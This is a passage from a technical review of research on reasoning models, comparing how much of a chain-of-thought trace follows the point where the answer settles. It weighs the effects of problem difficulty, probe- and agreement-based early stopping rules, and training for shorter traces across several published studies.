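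| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, four test sets | Largest jump in confidence (forced) | 77–87% | Formula counts sentences; leaves out questions the model answers correctly without reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, four test sets | Largest jump in confidence (forced) | 32–57% | Same |
| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | First lasting correct answer (forced) | 79% | Median over the 88% of traces that have one; length includes the reply |
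| Min and colleagues | Five open models | First arrival at the final answer | 41–52% | Ignores later changes of answer |
| Liu and Wang | Mathematics tasks | Convergence on the final answer | 40% | Counts steps |
| Guan and colleagues | Several models, four test sets | Earliest cut with the highest accuracy (forced) | 64% | Weights test sets equally; unsolved problems count as 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | QwQ, MATH500 | First correct solution (text) | 44% | Corrected for accuracy only roughly |

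Several models appear in more than one study, and two measurements of the same model can differ widely, as they do for Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-4B, 43% of tokens come after the last switch in answer on Datta and colleagues' numeric questions, while 79% come after the first lasting correct answer on Brown and colleagues' MATH-500 problems. Including traces whose answer never changes raises the 43% to 54%, and also using the smoothed results raises it to 63%. Much of the remaining gap may come from Brown and colleagues' choices, since they counted only traces that reached a correct answer early and kept it, took the median, and included the reply in the length. The questions also differ, because Datta and colleagues kept only those with a one-token answer.

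For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, the published shares of the trace are 25% after the last answer switch on Datta and colleagues' numeric questions and 32–57% after Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary. The boundary gives the higher share even though Scalena and colleagues drop the questions that the model can answer without reasoning, which should lower it. Late answer flips may explain this, because they move the last switch but not necessarily the largest jump in confidence. Datta and colleagues counted nearly 14 answer switches per trace for this model on numeric questions, about six of them brief flips.

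Across these studies, every open model measured by forcing wrote a substantial part of its reasoning after its answer, on most of the tasks. The text-based figures from Chen and colleagues and from Chang and colleagues support this, because they don't depend on cutting the trace or on an answer cue. The size of the share is much less certain, because for a given model it can change by 20 points or more with the averaging or the choice of event. That is as large as many of the differences between models.

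### Low figures and untested models

The clearest exceptions are tasks the model has to work through in order, such as Dalton's additions, where the accuracy of the forced answers often recovered only near the end of the trace. On AIME 2026, the share of the trace after the last switch was 16%, or 39% when traces whose answer never changed are included. With such traces included, the lowest figure in Datta and colleagues' main results is 31%, for gpt-oss-20b on numeric questions at medium effort. An average over a broad mix of questions can hide such cases, especially if the mix includes many multiple-choice questions that the model can answer at once.

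The models in these measurements are also fairly small. The largest that Datta and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters, only some of them active for any one token, and Min and colleagues' largest has 32 billion. The newest models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B, are no larger and have high shares, so the effect has not disappeared in recent open models of this size. Datta and colleagues warn that answers may behave differently in much larger models and much longer traces, and Scalena and colleagues did not study closed frontier models.

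The measurements also do not cover work without a single final answer. Each of Datta and colleagues' tool questions requires one choice from a list, whereas an agent that uses tools over many steps makes a series of decisions, each of which can depend on earlier results. Scalena and colleagues note that such tasks may have no commitment boundary, or one that takes a different form.

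## How the share changes with problem difficulty

The text after the answer usually makes up a larger share of tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits the common claim that reasoning models write the most unnecessary text on the easiest problems. This effect is much weaker in some models than in others, and the number of tokens after the answer is usually larger on hard problems.

The claim goes back to Chen and colleagues, who used the difficulty levels in MATH500, which run from level 1, typical of a US middle-school contest, to level 5, which includes problems like those in AIME. On levels 1 and 2, QwQ wrote an average of 3.7 solutions per response and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4.6. On levels 4 and 5, the averages were 3.0 and 3.9, although the responses were longer. At level 1, both models had an outcome efficiency below 50%. Unsolved problems also lower that score, but they are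 presumably rare at level 1, so the low score mostly means the first correct solution came early.

The revised version of their paper also covers DeepSeek-R1 on all three test sets, listed here in order of increasing difficulty. As before, the last column uses outcome efficiency divided by accuracy to give a rough estimate of the share of the trace that comes after the first correct solution.

| Test set | Model | Solutions | Tokens | Share after |
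|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | QwQ | 3.5 | 742 | 57% |
| GSM8K | QwQ | 3.1 | 773 | 47% |
| MATH500 | QwQ | 3.2 | 2,408 | 44% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 845 | 53% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1,056 | 49% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 47% |

From the easiest set to the hardest, the share falls by 13 percentage points for QwQ and 6 for DeepSeek-R1, while the responses become three times as long. Multiplying the average share by the average response length gives roughly 420 tokens after the answer first appears for QwQ on ASDIV and 1,050 on MATH500, so QwQ wrote more than twice as much text after the answer on the harder set.

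### Puzzles of increasing size

MATH500 problems differ in subject as well as in level. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) varies difficulty alone by using four puzzles that keep the same rules as they get bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three involve swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

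The researchers took 25 responses at each size from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model whose thinking was readable. They extracted every candidate solution from the traces, recorded how far through the trace each one came, and ran each through a simulator that checks every move. The method is text-based, but the simulator checks correctness far more reliably than a language model would.

On small puzzles (one to four disks in the Tower of Hanoi), the model often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles (five to seven disks), the wrong solutions came first and the correct ones mostly late. On the largest puzzles (eight or more disks), the traces contained no correct solution. The study shows where the solutions fall in the trace but doesn't convert this into a share of tokens.

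The results on the largest puzzles are open to objections. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 8,191 for thirteen disks. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the thirteen-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the model was allowed. Some river puzzles are impossible. The researchers used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs to carry, but under the puzzle's rules such a boat can take at most five pairs across, so a model scores zero on puzzles with six or more pairs whatever it writes.

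Another problem with using these traces to locate the answer is that the simulator detects only a written list of moves. A model could use its trace to work out the rule for moving the disks and write the list only in the reply. The simulator would then find no solution in the trace, even if the reply were correct. At eight disks the list already takes about 2,500 tokens, so leaving it out of the trace would be reasonable.

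These objections don't undermine the results for small and medium-sized puzzles. Seven disks need about 1,300 tokens of moves, well within the limit, and every tower has a solution. The token limit doesn't explain all the failures on large puzzles, because with twelve disks the model made its first wrong move within the first 50 moves. The shift from early to late solutions therefore seems real, but the evidence comes from one model and four puzzles.

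### Recall questions and graduate-level science

*Reasoning Theater* compares two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond usually requires several steps of reasoning. The models are DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, both far larger than those behind most of the figures above.

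The researchers measured when each model's final choice became identifiable in three ways:

- **An activation probe.** This is a small classifier trained to predict the final choice from the model's internal activations. It combines the activations of all the tokens so far. On MMLU-Redux it was right 88% of the time on average, compared with 32% for a simpler probe that used one token.
- **A forced answer.** The researchers compared the probabilities of the four option letters at each cut.
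- **A second model.** Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to identify the choice from the text of the trace so far.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the second model could not identify the choice until later. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. The same was true of 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514 traces (24%). On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

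To quantify this, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace and smoothed the curves. In each 5% slice of the trace, they took the difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the second model's curve, then averaged the differences. They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model | Compared with the second model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
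|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

If slopes are measured per full trace, a curve's average slope equals its total rise, so 0.417 means that the second model's accuracy rose by about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. The probe's accuracy rose less because it was already high at the start. The score is not a share of tokens, and it doesn't measure the gap between the curves, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the second model throughout. The low score for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond is informative only because the curves also start close together.

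The probe might have exaggerated the contrast, because the researchers trained it on MMLU-Redux and then used it unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, where its average accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 68%. But forced answers need no training and show the same contrast, so the probe's training can't be the main cause.

The contrast also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the score on GPQA-Diamond is almost zero, but for gpt-oss-120b it is still about half the MMLU-Redux score.

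The researchers then ran the MMLU-Redux questions through four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probe could generally identify the final answer earlier in the traces of larger models. Its accuracy rose quickly and levelled off for the 671-billion-parameter original, but for the smallest model it started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. One explanation is that the same questions are harder for a smaller model, which stores less knowledge in its weights and needs to reason longer.

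The trend is uneven, however. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar curves, and many of the probes for the 14 and 32 billion parameter models failed, possibly because of unstable training. The original model also differs from the distilled models in more than size. The researchers left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was too hard for the smaller models.

### Six models on four test sets

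The largest comparison comes from Guan and colleagues, who sampled 16 traces per question from each of six models on 963 questions, or 92,448 traces in all. They measure the share from the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, a point that can shift by chance. The table shows averages across the six models. The last two columns are approximate because they are the average length multiplied by the average share.

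| Test set | Right without reasoning | Right with full trace | Average tokens | Share after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69% | 95% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 800 | 2,900 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37% | 63% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 2,200 | 3,500 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26% | 62% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 4,300 | 6,400 |
| AIME, 2024–2026 | 13% | 67% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 5,600 | 7,500 |

MATH500 traces have the highest share of tokens after the answer and AIME traces the lowest, consistent with the common claim. But AIME traces have over twice as many tokens after the answer as MATH500 traces. The share falls because the number of tokens before the answer grows even more, about sevenfold.

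Most of the drop in the share is between MATH500 and the other three sets, so the share doesn't fall steadily with difficulty. Those three sets are within about four points of one another, and their 95% intervals overlap. In this table, the share follows the order of accuracy without reasoning more closely than the order of final accuracy. For example, AIME has the lowest share, although LiveCodeBench has the lowest final accuracy.

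The share differs by 22 points between MATH500 and AIME, about the same as the average difference between two traces of the same model on the same question (20 points). Part of that 20 is noise in choosing the best cut. The share in a single trace is therefore a poor guide to how hard the question was, although averages over hundreds of questions can still show a difference.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a different event. After each step of the trace, they made the model answer and computed the answer's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers and low when it strongly favours one. The entropy usually dropped sharply at one point, on average 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. These averages come from only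 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic.

### Task or model family

By contrast, Scalena and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that the position of the commitment boundary depends more on the model family than on the task.

Guan and colleagues' results can test this, because every model answered every question.

| Model | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
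| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 35% | 49% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89% | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 92% | 74% | 68% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 59% | 63% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79% | 65% | 56% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85% | 64% | 66% | 60% |

On MATH500, the share after the answer ranges from 45% to 92% across models, a difference of 47 points that falls to 13 without gpt-oss-20b. Each of the other five models varies by 23 to 32 points across the four test sets, so for them the test set matters more than the choice of model. All five are Qwen models or Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the evidence for a strong effect of model family comes from comparing gpt-oss-20b with these five.

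Xu and colleagues' three models also come from the Qwen family. The entropy drop differed by 22 or 23 points between easy and hard problems, but by only about four points between models. This is good evidence that difficulty matters within one family, but it can't show whether family matters more than difficulty.

Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, which may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that a model answers 69% of MATH500 questions and 13% of AIME questions correctly without reasoning, that the whole trace comes after the answer on these questions, and that half of it does on all the others. The average share of the trace after the answer would be about 85% on MATH500 and 57% on AIME. If the questions answered without reasoning were left out, both averages would be 50%, and the test set would seem to have no effect.

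Model families still differ widely under the same filter, so both findings can be true. Scalena and colleagues also saw an effect of difficulty. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when the model seriously considered another answer before its final one, and 306 tokens when it didn't. The researchers suggest that models spend a larger fraction of the trace choosing between answers on more complex tasks.

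### What "difficulty" stands for

These studies use "difficulty" for several different properties, and a problem can be hard by one and easy by another.

The MATH500 levels describe how hard a problem is for students. A model may find a problem easy for other reasons, such as having seen similar ones in training. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests the 2025 exam was easier, yet the models did worse on it. They suspect the models had seen more of the 2024 problems.

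MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ in subject matter and the kind of thinking required, as well as in difficulty. MATH500 and LiveCodeBench also differ in the form of the answer, which is a number in the first and a program in the second. A difference in the share between two datasets may come from any of these differences.

Within one puzzle, larger problems are harder, but size doesn't show which of two different puzzles is harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues therefore compare results mainly within each puzzle.

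In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure a question's difficulty by the fraction of several sampled responses that the model gets right. A question is hard if the model succeeds up to 25% of the time, partly solvable up to 75%, and easy above that. They tested three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH500 and found that the length of the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on easy and hard questions. On partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest when the response was about as long as the average correct response, and fell when it was much shorter or longer.

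Measuring difficulty by success rate has the advantage of being specific to the model, but the rate with a full trace can still group very different questions together. A model may need no reasoning to answer one question correctly every time, but need to work through another to do the same. Both count as easy, although the answer is available at the start of one trace and perhaps halfway through the other. The success rate without reasoning is at least as useful for locating the answer, and reporting both rates separates the two cases.

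When a question asks for a fact, the model may recall it immediately or not at all. More reasoning may help it eliminate options but can't supply a missing fact. Hard recall questions can therefore have a large share of text after the answer settles, even if that answer is wrong. This may partly explain why, among the harder sets, Datta and colleagues found the highest share on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model was right only 5% of the time. Hard calculations are more likely to have a small share, because the intermediate steps take up much of the trace.

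### How hard sets distort the share

Guan and colleagues' formula assigns a share of 100% to traces that never give a correct answer. On AIME, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B both have an average share of about 63%, but the first gets 85% of the questions right and the second 48%. If 10% of the first model's traces and 40% of the second's never gave a correct answer, the average share in the remaining traces would be 59% for the first and 38% for the second. This difference would not be visible in the published averages.

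Multiple-choice questions distort the share differently. A GPQA-Diamond trace has about 22 cuts, and the researchers sample 16 answers at each one, so the model will probably guess the correct letter at least once even if it can't solve the problem. The best cut is then wherever the most guesses happened to be correct. Failing to solve a problem would therefore produce a share of 100% on AIME but a nearly arbitrary share on GPQA-Diamond.

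Harder problems produce longer traces, and more of these reach the token limit, which lowers the measured share of the trace after the answer. For example, if a trace would have run to 50,000 tokens and the answer settles at 20,000, the share is 60%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it falls to 37.5%. If the answer has not settled by the limit, the measured share may be close to zero.

In Lorup's results, the share was 10 points lower on the hard set than on the broader one, but only 2 points lower among traces that finished with the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because keeping only correct, finished traces also removes the problems that were hardest for the model.

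The share of the trace that comes after the answer can fall as problems get harder, even if the model always does the same amount of checking. If it always spends 1,000 tokens checking, the share is 67% for an easy problem that takes 500 tokens to solve and 10% for a hard one that takes 9,000. A study should therefore also report the numbers of tokens before and after the answer, so that readers can tell whether the model checks hard problems less.

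### A cleaner test

A better test would vary the difficulty of one kind of problem and keep everything else as similar as possible. Dalton's additions come close, with two, four or six digits and a balanced number of carries in each set. But longer numbers also have longer answers, which are harder to get right when the model is forced to answer at a cut. Dalton chose an Instruct model because the Think version's output length grew more than proportionally with the number of digits. Even the Instruct model often failed to finish six-digit problems.

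Adding a list of two-digit numbers would avoid the first difficulty. A list of three numbers is easy and a list of thirty takes many more steps, but the total never has more than four digits. The test could run as follows:

1. Generate at least 100 new lists at each of several lengths, so that the model can't have seen the problems before.
2. Use one group of traces to estimate each model's success rate with and without reasoning, and another to locate the answer. Otherwise, a lucky trace would affect both the difficulty and the position.
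3. Set a token limit high enough for nearly every trace to finish. If many traces at one list length still reach the limit, leave out that length instead of dropping only the unfinished traces.
4. Force complete answers at token zero, at the end and at most 50 tokens apart in between, since a trace for a short list may contain only a few hundred tokens.
5. Record both the first correct readout and the settling point, which can be far apart in addition problems.
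6. For each list length, report the tokens before and after the settling point as well as the share. Keep traces with right and wrong answers separate, and include those whose answer never changes.

The test needs at least two model families, because the effect of difficulty may differ between them. It also needs enough traces. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 20 points between two traces of the same question implies a standard deviation of about 18 points. With one trace for each of 100 questions, this variation alone gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and differences between the questions add to it. Extra questions are more useful than extra traces of the same questions for comparing list lengths, but sixteen traces per question would still help estimate each question's success rate.

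If the number of tokens after the answer stays constant as the lists get longer, the share falls only because the calculation gets longer. If the number grows in proportion to the trace, the share stays constant, and the differences between existing test sets probably come from something other than the number of steps. If the number falls, the model writes less after the answer when the problem is harder.

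Repeating the test with recall questions, from familiar facts to obscure ones, would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of task. The recall questions could be compared with the original ones at points where the model has the same success rate without reasoning. If the share of the trace after the answer still differs, the kind of question is a more likely explanation than its difficulty.

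## Whether the later tokens could have been saved

Even if 60% of a trace's tokens come after the answer, a stopping rule may not be able to save them. The rule can use only what the model has generated so far, whereas researchers locate the answer point after the trace has ended. Finding the settling point, for example, requires every later readout. Ending a trace at a point found this way is hindsight stopping.

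The invented trace, whose forced answers at every hundredth token were 7, 9, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 12 and 12, shows the difference. Hindsight stopping at its settling point, token 700, saves 30% of the tokens and keeps the right answer, 12. An obvious stopping rule is to end the trace as soon as several readouts in a row agree:

| Agreeing readouts required | Stops at token | Answer | Tokens saved |
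|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 12 (right) | 70% |
| 3 | 600 | 15 (wrong) | 40% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12 (right) | 0% |

When the rule requires three agreeing readouts, it returns 15, although the full trace ends with the right answer. Requiring two works better here only because the first answer the model repeated happened to be right. The last two readouts are both 12 at token 300 and again at token 800, but the answer changes after token 300 and stays the same after token 800, so those two readouts are not enough to tell whether the answer will change.

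### Stopping when the readouts agree

Lorup tested this kind of rule on traces from Qwen3.5-9B, with readouts every 2,048 tokens. Hindsight stopping keeps every final answer, right or wrong, by construction. The token figures are fractions of the tokens in the full traces and include about 48 tokens for each readout.

| How the trace ends | Hard set: tokens | Hard set: accuracy | Broader set: tokens | Broader set: accuracy |
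|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 1.00 | 73.2% | 1.00 | 85.5% |
| Settling point (hindsight) | 0.44 | 73.2% | 0.35 | 85.5% |
| Three agreeing readouts | 0.45 | 64.0% | 0.56 | 83.1% |
| Two agreeing readouts | 0.30 | 59.5% | 0.40 | 81.0% |

On the hard set, the three-readout rule uses almost the same number of tokens as hindsight stopping but loses 9.2 points of accuracy, or about 117 of the 1,276 problems. The token counts are similar because two errors offset each other. The rule stops some traces too early, on an answer that the model would have revised, and stops others too late, because it needs two more readouts to confirm an answer that has already settled. On the broader set it loses only 2.4 points, but it uses 56% of the tokens, compared with 35% for hindsight stopping.

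A small part of the saving in every row comes from replacing the model's natural reply, which makes up roughly 5–7% of the tokens in a full response, with a short forced answer. A user who wants the explanation as well as the answer would not save those tokens.

The agreement rule should at least beat a method that ignores the readouts. In Lorup's data, stopping every trace at 8K thinking tokens gives an accuracy of 61.7% on the hard set and 82.6% on the broader one, which is 2.3 and 0.5 points below the three-readout rule. Judging by the published distribution of trace lengths, the cap and the rule use about the same number of tokens, so for this model, waiting for three readouts to agree is barely better than a plain cap.

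Lorup tested a modified version of Liu and Wang's rule, which stops a trace when *k* consecutive readouts agree. Liu and Wang take a readout at every sentence boundary and set *k* to 10 by default, so at 20 tokens a sentence, ten readouts span about 180 tokens. Lorup's three readouts span 4,096 tokens, so an answer must last much longer to trigger a stop, and no trace can stop before token 6,144. The original rule can stop short traces, but a provisional answer that lasts ten sentences is enough to trigger it.

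Liu and Wang's own measurements imply smaller savings. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its answers most often converged about 80% of the way through the reasoning on GSM8K and MATH-500, about 90% of the way on GPQA and AIME24, and almost immediately on NQ, a set of factual questions. Even hindsight stopping would therefore save only 10–20% of a typical trace on the mathematics and science questions, and a rule with *k* = 10 would stop nine sentences later. Liu and Wang conclude that early stopping is feasible and can cut costs without affecting answer quality. Lorup's losses don't refute this, because they come from a different model, readout spacing and *k*.

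On numeric questions, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's answer still changed 1.6 times per trace after they had smoothed away every answer that lasted fewer than three sentences, so *k* = 3 sentences is clearly too small there. Whether ten is enough probably depends on the model and the questions, and a larger *k* saves fewer tokens.

Agreement is more useful at the end of a trace. One way to raise accuracy is to sample two traces, accept the answer if they agree, and otherwise sample a third and take the majority. Lorup instead checked the last two readouts of the first trace, accepting its final answer if both matched and otherwise following the usual procedure. With Concise-9B on 2,310 problems, this gave 1,979 right answers, against 1,984 for the usual procedure, and used 67% as many tokens. Lorup registered the rule and the criteria for success before any of the test readouts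 existed. The first trace still runs to its natural end, so the saving comes from generating fewer extra traces.

### Cutting every trace at the same fraction

In September 2025, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* tested such cuts without any rule for choosing them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept over 90% of its originally correct answers on MATH500 when given the first 75% of each trace, and about three quarters when given the first half.

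The paper describes the loss at 75% as almost none, but "over 90%" is a loose bound. The same model solved 93% of MATH500 in Guan and colleagues' runs. If it started at 93% and lost just under a tenth of its correct answers, its accuracy would fall by nearly nine points, minus any gains on problems it had originally got wrong.

In a hindsight measurement of the same model on the same test set, Guan and colleagues found that, on average, 82% of its tokens came after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Yet cutting every trace in half lost about a quarter of the right answers. One possible reason is that the best cut comes late in some traces. Even if it comes 18% of the way through on average, it could fall beyond the halfway point in up to 35% of traces. Noise in choosing the best cut and the different answer cues may also explain part of the difference between the two results.

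Cutting a trace at a fraction of its length, such as 75%, is also possible only after the model has finished it. That doesn't matter for training, which is what the researchers wanted the shortened traces for. In live use, the equivalent is a token cap, which cuts only long traces, and those tend to come from harder problems.

### Stopping on a signal from inside the model

Better stopping rules use the model's activations. Researchers train a probe on traces whose forced answers they have already collected, so it learns what the activations look like once the answer has settled. On a new trace the probe needs no readouts, so running it after every sentence takes little compute.

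| Probe | Model and questions | Stops when | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and numeric | score passes an adjustable threshold | about 500 per question | falls by less than 2% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, numeric | same, with a looser threshold | about 1,000 per question | falls by about 4% |
| *Reasoning Theater* | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | probe is 95% confident | 68% | keeps 97% of the original |
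| *Reasoning Theater* | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | probe is 80% confident | 50% | keeps 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | one "final guess" label | 39% | keeps 89% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | five "final guess" labels in a row | 26% | keeps 98% of the original |

The last column mixes two scales. Keeping 97% of the original accuracy means that a model that scored 90% would now score about 87%.

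Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the forced answer at each sentence matches the forced answer at the end. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations at the sentence's last token into a score between 0 and 1. A probe trained on all four kinds of question did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that the signal is not specific to one task. Their figures imply traces of roughly 2,000 tokens on numeric questions, so saving 1,000 tokens removes about half of the reasoning.

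The probe beat the paper's baseline, a rule that stops at random. That baseline is weak because in 59% of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces the answer never changed from the first readout, so stopping anywhere would have given the same answer. A token cap or an immediate answer would have been a harder baseline to beat.

*Reasoning Theater* reports different savings in its abstract and in its section on early exit. The abstract reports that stopping early saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, without giving confidence thresholds. The more specific results from the early-exit section, shown in the table, give a smaller saving on MMLU-Redux and a larger one on GPQA-Diamond, so anyone quoting a figure should include its threshold. The thresholds also differ between the two datasets, and someone with a new kind of question would have to choose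 one without knowing the result.

This method takes the option the probe favours as the answer and never asks the model to reply, so it works only where the possible answers are a short fixed list. The simpler one-token probes in *Reasoning Theater* did badly at naming the answer. That doesn't contradict Datta and colleagues, whose linear probe had the easier job of judging whether the answer had settled.

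Scalena and colleagues use a probe that combines the activations of several sentences and labels each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess. After a chosen number of final-guess labels in a row, they end the thinking and force an answer. Requiring more labels saves fewer tokens and loses fewer answers, as with the agreement rules. The probe did better than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, even though that baseline requires knowing the full length. Cutting at a fixed fraction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to as little as 57%.

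The probe, trained on MATH-500, transferred unevenly to other kinds of problem. When stopping required two labels in a row, it saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and only 6% on ZebraLogic. Accuracy also fell most on ZebraLogic, from 97% to 86%. In the worst combination of model and test set, the probe signalled before the commitment boundary in 21% of traces. Scalena and colleagues warn that stopping even a small fraction of traces too soon may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical work.

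The paper's filters make these results harder to generalise. They exclude questions for which the model needed no reasoning, where the probe might save more tokens, and traces in which confidence rose only a little, where commitment is probably harder to detect.

### What an ideal rule could save

Guan and colleagues worked out how much any rule could save if it made perfect choices. From the accuracy curves they had already measured, they compute the choice of stopping points with the highest average accuracy for a given average budget of thinking tokens. They do this for three strategies, which differ in what the rule may choose:

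| What the rule chooses | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Budget at which it reaches that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| One token cap for each question | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The budgets are percentages of the tokens that full reasoning uses, averaged over six models and four test sets. Full reasoning is 72.3% accurate. The order of the three strategies is guaranteed, because a token cap can be set to zero or to the full length, and separate stopping points can reproduce any cap. The finding is therefore the size of the gaps between them. Most of the possible saving requires stopping in the middle of a trace, and a good part of it requires stopping two traces of the same question at different points.

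The 14.2% is far below the 35–44% that Lorup found for hindsight stopping, partly because Lorup's rule must keep every answer, including the wrong ones, while Guan and colleagues' ideal rule only has to match the average accuracy. Suppose a model settles on the right answer to one question at token 500 of 5,000, and on a wrong answer to another at token 8,000 of 10,000. Stopping both at those points uses 8,500 of the 15,000 tokens, or 57%. The ideal rule can skip the reasoning on the second question and use only 500 tokens, or 3%, with the same average accuracy. To do that in practice, a rule would have to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

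The 14.2% has the same weaknesses as the curves, since the best cuts are partly due to luck and the budget doesn't count any reasoning in the forced answers. The true minimum is probably higher, but the published results don't show by how much.

Guan and colleagues then adapted one published method for each strategy and scored it on the same recorded traces. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, Predictive Scheduling predicts a token budget, and ThinkBrake stops the reasoning when the end-of-thinking token becomes nearly as likely as the most likely alternative. All three fell below the ideal curve for their strategy. This was guaranteed, because each curve is the best result possible on those traces, so only the size of the gap is informative. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the predictors.

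### Training the model to write less

Training can remove later tokens without any stopping rule. Lorup made Concise-9B by having Qwen3.5-9B write four solutions to each of about 3,000 problems, then training it on the two shortest correct ones that finished naturally. About 9% of the training examples came from a different step, in which the model read its own four attempts and worked out the answer again. Lorup repeated the process once. Each round of training took about an hour on one GPU, not counting the time to generate the solutions.

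On 8,983 problems not used in training, Concise-9B used 0.66 times as many tokens as the original model and scored 82.0%, against 82.2%. By Lorup's statistical test, the two scores are within one point of each other. On the hard set, Concise-9B used 0.69 times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. Capping the original model's thinking at 16K tokens there would use about as many tokens as Concise-9B, judging by the original model's trace lengths, but would lower its accuracy to 67.6%, more than five points below Concise-9B's.

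Across the hard and broader sets, training halved the average thinking after the settling point, from 7,506 tokens to 3,692, and cut the thinking before it by 12%. The thinking after the settling point accounted for 86% of the saved tokens. Training kept accuracy within a percentage point, but it removed only 35% of the thinking in total, well below the 59% that came after the settling point in the original model.

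The equal accuracy also depends on the limit of 32K thinking tokens, which cut off 93 of Concise-9B's traces on the hard set and 213 of the original model's. When Lorup let those traces continue to 80K tokens, Concise-9B gained 11 correct answers and the original gained 32. Concise-9B then solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, and 15 of the 25 were in competition mathematics. The size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% interval is 1 to 49 problems), but training probably removed some text that was leading to right answers.

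The recipe also needs to start with a verbose model. It cut the tokens of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B to 0.57 of the original on a mixed set of 498 problems, with accuracy within two points. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already wrote much shorter traces than either Qwen model, it saved only 1–4%. Lorup's explanation is that training can select only from solutions the model already writes, and a terse model writes few that are much shorter than usual.

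## Whether the later tokens do anything

Lorup's training removed half of the thinking after the settling point with almost no loss of accuracy under the usual token limit, which makes it tempting to conclude that the removed text did nothing. The argument for that conclusion starts from a measurement and adds three claims that the measurement doesn't contain:

1. After some point in a trace, the forced answer stays the same.
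2. Later text that leaves nearly every answer unchanged is worth nothing.
3. The answer does not depend on the later text.
4. The model had made its decision by that point, so the later text only explains it.

Even if this is true, the model may not have needed every token before the answer.

### An answer that stays the same

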